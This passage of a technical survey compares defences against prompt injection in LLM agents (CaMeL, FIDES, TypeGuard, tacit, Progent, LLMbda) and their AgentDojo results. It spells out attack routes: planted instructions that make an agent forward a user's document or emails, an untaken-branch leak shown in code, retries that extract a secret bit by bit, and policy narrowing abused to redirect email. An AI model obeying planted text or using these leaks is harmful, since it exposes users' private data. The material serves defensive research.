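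Access to files also expires. The agent's code requests a folder for a particular block of code, and the capability for that folder becomes invalid when the block ends. If the block returns a function that would open a file later, the compiler rejects it because the function's type would have to include the expired capability. A restricted "safe mode" bans the language features that could hide a capability from the compiler.

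Odersky and colleagues assume that the model running the agent could itself be malicious, whereas the systems in earlier sections trust their models until an attacker's text reaches them. The guarantees still have limits. Code could leak a little information through its running time. If the agent starts an external program, the type checker can't control what that program does, so protection depends on the list of permitted commands.

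### When the acting model reads untrusted text

Neither TypeGuard nor tacit requires a complete plan before the agent has read anything. TypeGuard's generated code can call the agent again and pass along what it has found. For example, the agent can look at one search result to check that its keywords work, then decide whether to refine the search or write to the file. The new call must follow the same rules as the first, or stricter ones. tacit runs a single agent in an ordinary loop, and its compiler checks each piece of code the agent submits.

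Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage over CaMeL, because the agent can adapt to what it reads. A sub-agent that has read untrusted data can also still use any tools its label permits, whereas a quarantined model has no tools. Odersky and colleagues add that tacit lets agents write their own functions and uses a standard compiler, so nobody has to build and maintain a special interpreter.

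But the types, and the checks built into the functions they permit, now have to provide all the protection. Suppose the meeting notes contain an instruction to forward the user's recent emails. CaMeL won't follow it, even without a policy, because the plan already exists. An agent using TypeGuard or tacit might read the instruction and write code to carry it out, which will run if the rules allow it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted text can influence tacit's agent. Zhou and colleagues tested the worst case by forcing TypeGuard's sub-agents to follow planted instructions, and some of the attacks succeeded when the information-flow policies were off.

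A well-typed program can also send Bob's document to the wrong person. Suppose a developer gives tacit's agent the document as plain text, along with an email function that accepts any address. Code that emails the document to the attacker would then pass the type check. Wrapping the document in `Classified` would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from emailing the document to Bob. The developer would have to add a function that accepts wrapped documents and checks whether the recipient may read them, which is what CaMeL's policy on permitted readers does.

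### Progent: permissions for one task

Developers can limit a centralized agent's permissions without making it write typed code. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sits between the agent and its tools and treats the agent as a black box. For each task, it keeps a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to `alice`. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error so the agent can try something else.

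Each rule can cover a single tool with particular arguments for the length of one task. This makes the rules about as narrow as classical capabilities, although they differ in that the agent doesn't hold a token for each right. Choosing a set of tools in advance is less precise, since an agent given a Slack tool could send messages to anyone.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an attacker's text could mislead this model, ordinary code checks every change. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

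*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, tests this. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but a change that adds permissions needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

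In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting policy |
| Alice's email | Allow reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
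| The user's Slack name, `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` | Automatic |
| An email with a planted order to forward the inbox | Allow email to the attacker, if the order fools the model | Needs approval |

This is an action-open request, which is hard to handle by choosing the tools in advance. Progent can start with very few permissions and add more as the task requires them, but the legitimate expansion and the malicious one both go to the approver, and Progent can't distinguish them. Developers can have a person decide, refuse all expansions, or approve them all automatically. Automatic approval gives up the protection against added permissions.

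*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because it covers only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent writes to the user. It also warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses the second concern if the approver notices the problem.

Even narrowing the policy can help an attacker. In Bob's case, the first policy might allow only opening the notes. Allowing an email would then expand the policy, and the user could check the address before approving the change. But since the user asked for an email, the model might allow email to any address from the start. If the agent then reads the attacker's address in the notes, the model could propose allowing email only to that address. Progent would apply this change without asking anyone because it removes permissions.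 The agent could then send the document to the attacker, and Progent would block an email to Bob.

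## Leaks in flow tracking and what has been proved

Policies that check labels or capabilities work only if the program tracking the data misses no flows. Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's interpreter and found several flows that it misses. They also built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that its tracking has no such gaps.

### The branch that does not run

As noted above, CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider only if a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. But the program can use two variables to pass the information along:

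```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

When CaMeL runs an assignment inside a branch with a secret condition, it marks the variable as secret. If the branch doesn't run, the variable keeps its old label.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
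| Start | Both variables are true and public | Both variables are true and public |
| Test the balance | `tmp` becomes false and secret | Branch skipped; `tmp` stays true and public |
| Test `tmp` | Branch skipped; `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| Test `rich` | The condition is public, so the email goes out | No email |

In both runs `rich` ends up public, but its value reveals whether the balance is high. Garby and colleagues trace this trick to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton.

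A checker could examine both branches before the program runs, but agents often write new code as they run, so there may be no complete program to examine. The usual alternative is to stop the program when it is about to change something public inside a branch that depends on secret data. That would stop the high-balance run at `tmp = False`, and neither run would send the email. Someone who can see that the program stopped still learns one bit, a leak that most information-flow systems accept.

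### How retries turn one bit into many

A leak of one bit per run is tolerable only if nobody can run the program repeatedly. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again when a plan fails. The loop doesn't carry labels from one attempt to the next, even though each new attempt depends on error messages from the previous one.

The policy can block or allow an attempt depending on a secret, so a program that adjusts its question after each attempt can extract the whole secret bit by bit. Ten attempts, each halving the range, would be enough to find a balance between $0 and $1,023 to the exact dollar. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but without any formal guarantee.

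Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string makes the value trusted. If the plan for Bob's document inserted the address from the notes into a longer string to form the recipient, the address would lose its untrusted mark.

An attacker can't easily exploit the first two gaps, because both require a program that leaks, and the planner that writes CaMeL's programs never reads the attacker's text. But planners make mistakes, and some leaks depend less on what the planner writes. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks, one of which used an error that an attacker can trigger.

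Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, considered which of the criticisms apply to their version. It inherits the untaken-branch problem because it builds on CaMeL's interpreter. Their design depends on keeping anything derived from tool results out of the instructions that one agent gives another, and the interpreter could fail to detect that an instruction depends on a tool result. Their security argument assumes the interpreter enforces this rule correctly. The retry leak doesn't affect their version because their implementation never retries a failed plan.

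### Separation as a few lines of code

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. It adds operations for managing a conversation with a model:

- `@` sends a prompt and returns the model's answer, which may itself be code to run.
- `fork` runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

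The programmer can then write a quarantined model as a short function that forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the untrusted text with a question, and returns the answer. The untrusted text never enters the main conversation. Unlike in CaMeL or FIDES, the programmer can use this separation for one step and leave it out for the next.

Every value has a label, and the conversation has its own label, which rises as in taint tracking. Any code the model writes in reply runs under the conversation's label. The program can also test a label, or stop if a value's label breaks a policy.

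The same language can express a centralized agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to remind Bob about a meeting, but an email contains a planted request to cancel it. An agent with a single conversation reads the email and sends a cancellation, which LLMbda marks as untrusted. An email function that accepted only trusted subjects and bodies would have blocked the cancellation, but also the genuine reminder. In the separated version, the planner writes the subject and body before the agent opens the email, and a quarantined call extracts Bob's address. The reminder passes the check, although the recipient remains untrusted.

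Because LLMbda tracks everything, an agent written in it can't retry in the usual way. If a failed attempt has read untrusted data, the untrusted label carries over to the next attempt and eventually to the final plan. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, therefore tests its plan first on made-up accounts, where reading a file returns a placeholder and sending money does nothing. It rewrites the plan until it runs without errors, then writes a final version for the real accounts. These tests don't reveal label errors, though, so a plan that breaks a policy fails only when it runs on the real accounts.

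### The noninterference theorem

Noninterference means that changing hidden inputs can't change what an observer sees. For confidentiality, the hidden inputs are secrets and the observer sees only public results. For integrity, the hidden inputs are the attacker's text and the observer sees only trusted values.

Language models answer at random, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Let *C* be a conversation and *e* a program. Write *C*₀, *e*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁, *e*₁ if the two starting points look identical to an observer at level *m*, and ⟦*C*, *e*⟧ₘ for the probability of each result that this observer could see. The strictest version would require the two sets of probabilities to be equal. LLMbda guarantees something slightly weaker:

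if *C*₀, *e*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁, *e*₁, then ⟦*C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ.

Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are *compatible*, written μ ⌣ ν, if some third set ω adds up to at most 1 and gives every result at least as high a probability as both μ and ν do. The probabilities in μ and ν can add up to less than 1 because some runs stop at a policy check or never finish.

Suppose a program answers yes or no, and its behaviour depends on a secret:

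| Secret | Answers yes | Answers no | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The first two rows are compatible because 50% yes and 50% no covers both. The second program could become the first if more of its runs finished. The first and third rows are incompatible because covering both would take 80% yes and 50% no, which adds up to more than 100%. The theorem rules out a program that behaves like the first row with one secret and like the third with another.

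The property, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* (TIPNI), limits how much an observer can learn from unfinished runs. Half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities can't exceed the average chance of not finishing. In the first two rows, both quantities are 25%. If a program always finishes, the bound is zero, so the two sets must be equal.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues defined a second way of running programs. It skips any computation that depends on data hidden from the observer and substitutes an empty value. Since it never uses the hidden data, it gives the same probabilities for both starting points. It also finishes at least as often as the real program and gives every result at least as much probability. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω.

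The noninterference theorem for LLMbda covers every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by a model, and it holds even if an attacker controls the model. Costa and colleagues also proved a noninterference theorem for FIDES, but only for one fixed agent loop, and their confidentiality guarantee, explicit secrecy, does not cover leaks through the choice of actions. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

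Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that TIPNI also rules out some behaviour that control-flow integrity allows. Under TIPNI, a false hotel rating can't change anything that the observer is supposed to trust, so the program must either stop or mark the resulting booking as untrusted.

The theorem allows a stopped run to reveal one bit, so a retry loop outside LLMbda would bring back the leak found in CaMeL. It compares only final results and conversations, so it doesn't cover leaks through running time. It also assumes correct labels, so the developer of the tools has to mark each source properly and check labels before every sensitive action. No theorem can rule out mistakes such as marking a public web page as trusted.

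### What checking in Lean adds

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. People can easily overlook a case in a proof like this one, where the second way of running programs alone has 76 rules, but Lean accepts the theorem only if every case is covered.

LLMbda's security proof also applies to the program that runs. A further theorem shows that the interpreter produces results with exactly the probabilities used in the proof, provided the model's answers follow the assumed probabilities. Garby and colleagues believe this is the first agent program with machine-checked security theorems. CaMeL's rules for tracking data exist only as Python code, which makes them hard to audit, and a proof about a description of that code could miss mistakes in the code itself.

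The Lean proof doesn't cover the network request to the model, and it treats the model as a table of unknown answers. The tools in the experiments were LLMbda functions acting on simulated accounts, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their calculus needs a better way to represent outside services.

### Endorsement

An agent that strictly obeyed these rules couldn't do much of what people ask. Three of AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks require it to read an untrusted file and then take an action that accepts only trusted values. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` operation, which relabels a value as trusted.

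Endorsing a value changes its integrity label but not its confidentiality label. Write *i* for a value's integrity, *s* for its confidentiality, *t* for the integrity the programmer requests, and *pc* for the label of the circumstances in which the operation runs. The value's label changes from

(*i*, *s*) to *pc* ⊔ (*t*, *s*).

A secret password is still secret after endorsement. Garby and colleagues prove this for whole programs. Whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, secrets can't reach public results except through runs that fail to finish. They call this property *insulated* TIPNI.

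The *pc* term also restricts endorsement. If untrusted text influenced the decision to run an endorsement, *pc* is untrusted and so is the result. An attacker therefore gains nothing directly by persuading a model to write `endorse`. But if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text and then uses it to generate code, the new code counts as trusted and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again, which would block none of the endorsements the banking agent needs.

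They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list, which limits an attacker's influence as typed answers do in FIDES. This works for categories and yes-or-no answers, but it would reject the account numbers and amounts that the banking tasks need.

The risk remains for account numbers. The only attacks that succeeded against Randori replaced the contents of a file after the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in it. By making that request, the user had effectively chosen to trust whatever the file contained.

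Other researchers try to check the value before trusting it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns against asking a second model whether a value looks right, since the value may contain text written to persuade that model. In its agent, SA-CUA, a component first uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, without ever seeing the value. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted. For Bob's document, the expected address could come from the user's contacts.

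*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also limits where an endorsed value can go. A model may propose a time interval or a file path, but ordinary code puts it into a standard form, checks it and releases it for use in one particular field. A value approved as a meeting time couldn't become the recipient of an email.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Some tasks require disclosing private data. Dongol describes an assistant that answers anyone's meeting requests with the user's availability. Noninterference would forbid this, because the reply depends on private data. Endorsement doesn't help, since it changes only integrity. Declassification, the equivalent operation for secrets, would require someone to write a release rule for each task.

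Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that has the same plan and security checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart through it, some input would let them tell the same two apart through the reference agent. An email that orders the assistant to send the calendar causes no additional leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained it. An order to include a password-reset code does cause an additional leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

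Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted data, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that neither secrets nor the security checks affect when the model obeys. Dongol checked this theorem and verdicts on 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. The rule would prevent an instruction in the meeting notes from making the agent email secrets to an outsider, but it would also prevent the agent from sending Bob his document. The definition doesn't count this failure as a problem because the reference agent would fail in the same way.

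Approvals let the agent keep a tool. If the user approves only the use of email, an injected message can go out before the planned one and use up the approval. Approving the exact message prevents this, but timing can still leak information. If an injection tries to send a secret, the call succeeds only when the secret matches the approved message, which then goes out slightly early, so someone watching the timing learns whether the two match.

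Relative security can also be too permissive. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret then counts as secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them even without the injection. Dongol's results don't cover injections that misuse a tool without leaking data, or centralized agents, which have no fixed plan to compare with.

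### Gaps that data tracking leaves open

Tallam and Miller list weaknesses in CaMeL that better labels alone wouldn't fix, along with possible remedies.

| Gap | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the first prompt | A phishing message persuades the user to give the agent a harmful request | Screen requests for suspicious links, phrases that override instructions, and unusual text |
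| Manipulated output | A summary repeats a planted instruction, and the user follows it | Scan answers before showing them |
| Loop counts | A program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number | Limit the loop, combine the calls, or apply stricter checks |
| Errors | A step fails only for certain secrets | Return errors as ordinary values and handle success and failure alike |
| Timing | A step takes longer for some secrets than others | Remove precise clocks and make each step take as long as its slowest case |

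The first two remedies are detectors, so they are weak against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* points out that CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to address misleading text shown to the user.

The remedies for loops and errors are easier to enforce because they change what the program can do. Making every step take as long as its slowest case would slow an agent down a lot, since a single model call can take seconds and the time varies. Tallam and Miller report no tests of these remedies against attackers.

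They also propose sorting actions by risk, so that users see fewer requests for approval. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check of the data's source, and changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Emails, payments and other actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders would need full capability checks and multi-factor approval. Sending Bob his document would be in this last group, so the user would have to approve it even if the address were correct.

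Their most ambitious proposal was to replace CaMeL's restricted Python with a small language and prove noninterference for it by machine. Garby and colleagues did much of this a year later with LLMbda, though the models had never seen its syntax and sometimes made mistakes writing it.

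## Security and utility measured side by side

Policies and separation both stop some attacks and block some legitimate requests. Most of the evidence on how often they do so comes from AgentDojo.

### FIDES and a centralized agent in 2025

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary centralized agent through all four AgentDojo settings with GPT-4o, five times each. They used the benchmark's *Tool Knowledge* attack, a fixed message from an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. The counts of successful attacks below exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers rejected after checking by hand.

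| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, no policies | 33 | 11 | 48 | 60 | 152 |
| Centralized, tools chosen in advance | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| FIDES, no policies | 1 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| Centralized, with policies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FIDES without policies still allowed 21 attacks because its planner can inspect a variable and then act on the untrusted text inside. A centralized agent that chose its tools in advance resisted attacks just as well with a single model and no variables. Policies stopped every attack in both designs, so the designs differ in how many tasks they can still complete.

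The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there were no attacks, again over five runs. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Model | Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Centralized | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Centralized, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
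| GPT-4o | FIDES | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Centralized | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1 | Centralized, with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1 | FIDES, with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Policies roughly halve the centralized agent's utility because they block consequential actions for the rest of the task once the agent reads any untrusted text. FIDES avoids much of this loss by keeping the untrusted text in variables.

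Travel is the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after an untrusted read, as long as no confidential data goes to the wrong people, which never happens in these tasks. The policies therefore reduce the centralized agent's utility little or not at all, while FIDES still has to work through variables, which GPT-4o did badly. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, but the centralized agent still led with 75%.

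The figures also show how much utility is lost to hiding data and how much to the policies. With GPT-4o, the task completion rate of FIDES without policies was 24 percentage points below the centralized agent's, and the policies lowered it by another 11. With o1, hiding data lowered the rate by only 6 points, but the policies lowered it by a further 17. A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, such as confusing two names, but it still can't schedule a payment based on an untrusted file if the policy forbids it.

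Attacks reduced the centralized agent's utility on Slack even when policies prevented the hijacking. With GPT-4o and policies enabled, it completed 9.5% of Slack tasks under attack, compared with 41.9% for FIDES.

### CaMeL and Randori on banking tasks in 2026

In July 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on newer models and compared it with Randori, their own agent. They used only the banking setting, with its 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, and ran each case three times. A complete set for one model is therefore 48 runs without attacks and 432 with them.

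They also sorted the 144 pairs of user task and injection task by whether the attacker could use the planner's program. In 97 pairs the attacker can't, because the attack needs a tool call or file read that the program would never contain. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the program has no payment step for an attacker to exploit. Separation alone should defeat these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the program may already contain every step the attacker needs, so protection depends on enforcing rules about the data.

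| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted, separation should suffice | Attacks resisted, enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
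| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

Some of the attacked CaMeL runs never finished, which is why its totals are smaller.

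Turning on CaMeL's policies cut its completed runs from 32 or 34 to 18. Randori's checks are always on, yet with endorsement it completed 31 to 36 runs and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori combines near-perfect security with the utility of an agent without enforcement.

Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison is not entirely even. Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage. Without it, Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18, and looser rules may account for some of the remaining gap. The comparison also covers only sixteen tasks, so the confidence intervals are wide. With GPT-5.2, the 95% interval for utility is 56% to 94% for Randori and 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policies.

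CaMeL resisted nearly all the attacks in the 47 harder pairs even with its policies off. These results are therefore better evidence of how much the policies reduce utility than of how much protection they add.

### A plan that obeys the file

Among the 97 easier pairs, two attacks succeeded against CaMeL, though both should have been impossible. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner never saw the file, but it wrote a loop that could carry out the file's instructions with any tool, so the attacker could call a tool by naming it in the file.

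Control-flow integrity still held because the file only selected among branches already in the plan. But when the plan has a branch for every tool, that guarantee no longer limits the attacker. CaMeL's policies would then have to catch the resulting calls. In the completed runs with policies on, no attack succeeded.

The agent in *SPA* also plans before it reads. Without information-flow checks, four of the injection tasks succeeded against it, but only when paired with that same user task. With the checks on, all 949 attacked runs were safe.

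### When the user asks the agent to do what a document says

The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were both runs of a single pair, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The pair was the file replacement described earlier, in which the user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker has changed.

Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was also a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. Forbidding endorsement blocked the attack on Randori, but it also ruled out the three banking tasks that depend on endorsement.

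Excluding this case is consistent, since the user chose to trust the file, but paying a bill from a document is an ordinary request. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often as users let content an attacker can reach determine more of the details or actions, even when the agent has a strong filter. A centralized agent is exposed in the same way. Requiring payees to be already known would stop an outsider, as it does for Bob's document, but the user would then have to approve each new payee.

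### Typed code and newer models

Garby and colleagues also cite results for the two systems that check an agent's code with types. In its first published test, TypeGuard resisted all 105 Slack attacks. It completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL with policies. Across the four settings, tacit resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks. Because both systems rely entirely on their types for protection, Garby and colleagues argue that all these attacks belong in the harder group.

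Zhou and colleagues have since repeated the TypeGuard comparison on newer models. They ran each of the 21 Slack tasks once without attacks.

| Model | TypeGuard, policies off | TypeGuard, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

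With policies off, the two systems complete similar numbers of tasks, so writing the whole plan in advance doesn't seem to reduce task completion much here. With policies on, TypeGuard completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Part of that gap may be due to the policies themselves, which differ between the two systems. In TypeGuard, a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source.

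Zhou and colleagues tried three stock attack texts, each on all 105 pairs. Every model resisted every attack in both systems, even with policies off, so to test the policies they had to simulate a hijack that always works. Whenever a TypeGuard sub-agent received text containing the opening words of the stock attack, they removed the sub-agent's real task and left only the attacker's text. They ran the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 attacks per model.

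| Model | Attacks that succeeded, policies off | Attacks that succeeded, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

This test is better evidence for the policies than one the model can pass by ignoring the attack, because it shows that the policies hold even after a model has been fooled. It doesn't measure how often a real attacker would fool a model.

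Odersky and colleagues tested tacit on all four settings with the stock attacks and compared the results with CaMeL's published ones for the same models. The percentages seem to cover the attacked runs, since tacit's banking score of 56.94% corresponds to 82 of 144.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
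| Gemini 2.5 Pro | tacit | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini | tacit | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues describe tacit's utility as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini tacit scores 28 points lower on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack. CaMeL's travel score depends almost entirely on the planner model. It is 1.4% with one model and 74.3% with the other.

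AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can divert an agent, while tacit's types are meant to keep secrets from leaking. Odersky and colleagues therefore built a separate test with 131 trials per model, some with planted instructions and some where the user asks for the secrets directly. No secrets leaked when they were wrapped in `Classified`. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Both models also completed more ordinary tasks with the wrapper.

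### How much depends on the policy

Strict policies sharply reduce utility in other agents too. The planner in *SPA* completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without information-flow checks and 29.0% with them. About 53% of runs stopped at a check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to an argument that required trusted data, as the plan for Bob's document does with his address.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 user tasks. An agent also called SecureClaw, which kept the ordinary loop, completed 59. Progent, which limits a centralized agent's tool calls with task-specific rules, also completed 59 but let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw did.

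These tests change the agent and the rules together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closer to isolating the rules, because it applies different policies to the same centralized GPT-4o agent. With AgentDojo's built-in defence and no further policy, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks. Adding the information-flow policy from FIDES reduced this to 33.2%, while adding a policy based on the data's provenance reduced it to 62.5%. Changing only the policy therefore nearly doubled utility, a difference about as large as many of those reported between designs.

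### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to policies. Researchers generally count a task as failed when a policy blocks a call, but they let the undefended agent act without restriction, even though anyone using it for serious work would want a person to approve its consequential actions. The group, which includes several of the people who built FIDES, counts those approvals instead.

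They ran AgentDojo five times with o3-mini. The centralized agent without policies asked for approval before every consequential action, and the others asked only when a call broke a policy. The middle column gives the total approvals across the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized, no policies | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Centralized, with policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
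| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Policies make the agent more useful by this measure because the program can allow safe actions without human approval. Separation helps further because the planner stays trusted for longer.

Prudentia is the group's improved version of FIDES. It shows the planner which labels and policies apply, requires the planner to justify opening a variable, and lets it ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%.

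The measure assumes that people approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. Fewer approval requests may help them pay attention, but each endorsement also covers more. If an attacker adds an item to a to-do list and the user endorses the list without noticing, the user has authorised that item too.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Standard attacks have become too easy to resist. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Indirect Prompt Injections* with a *sanitizer*, a language model that deletes anything resembling a planted instruction from each tool result before the agent reads it. They tested it alongside other defences for centralized agents, using GPT-4o and AgentDojo's *Important Instructions* text. CaMeL's figures come from its own designers.

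| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |

On the benchmark, the sanitizer is as secure as CaMeL and far more useful, but like the detectors discussed earlier, it may miss attacks worded in new ways. Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the benchmark is too weak, and they propose attacks that adapt to the defence.

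Wang and colleagues add that, because the tasks are mostly fixed in advance, an attack can succeed with a template that ignores the context.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent did very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but that the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experimenters then added a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act.

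The FIDES tests labelled exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks target as untrusted, so no attack could appear in a trusted field. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will target. If it wrongly trusts a field that outsiders can edit, the same policies could let an attack through, and these tests can't measure how often that would happen.

Garby and colleagues calculate that a system that resisted 141 of 141 attacks could have a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, because those runs repeat only 47 pairs. The averaging method also affects the comparison. According to *SecOPD* (2026), the current AgentDojo has 949 pairs, of which 560 are in workspace, where tasks rarely depend on the content of untrusted data. An average over all pairs therefore favours the compartmentalized design more than an average over the four settings.

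AgentDojo also makes scoring errors in both directions. Costa and colleagues found three kinds of false alarm among the attacks:

- **Blocked calls:** one Slack check counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a tool, even if the policy stops the call from running.
- **Permitted actions:** one attack creates a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing and which the policy allows.
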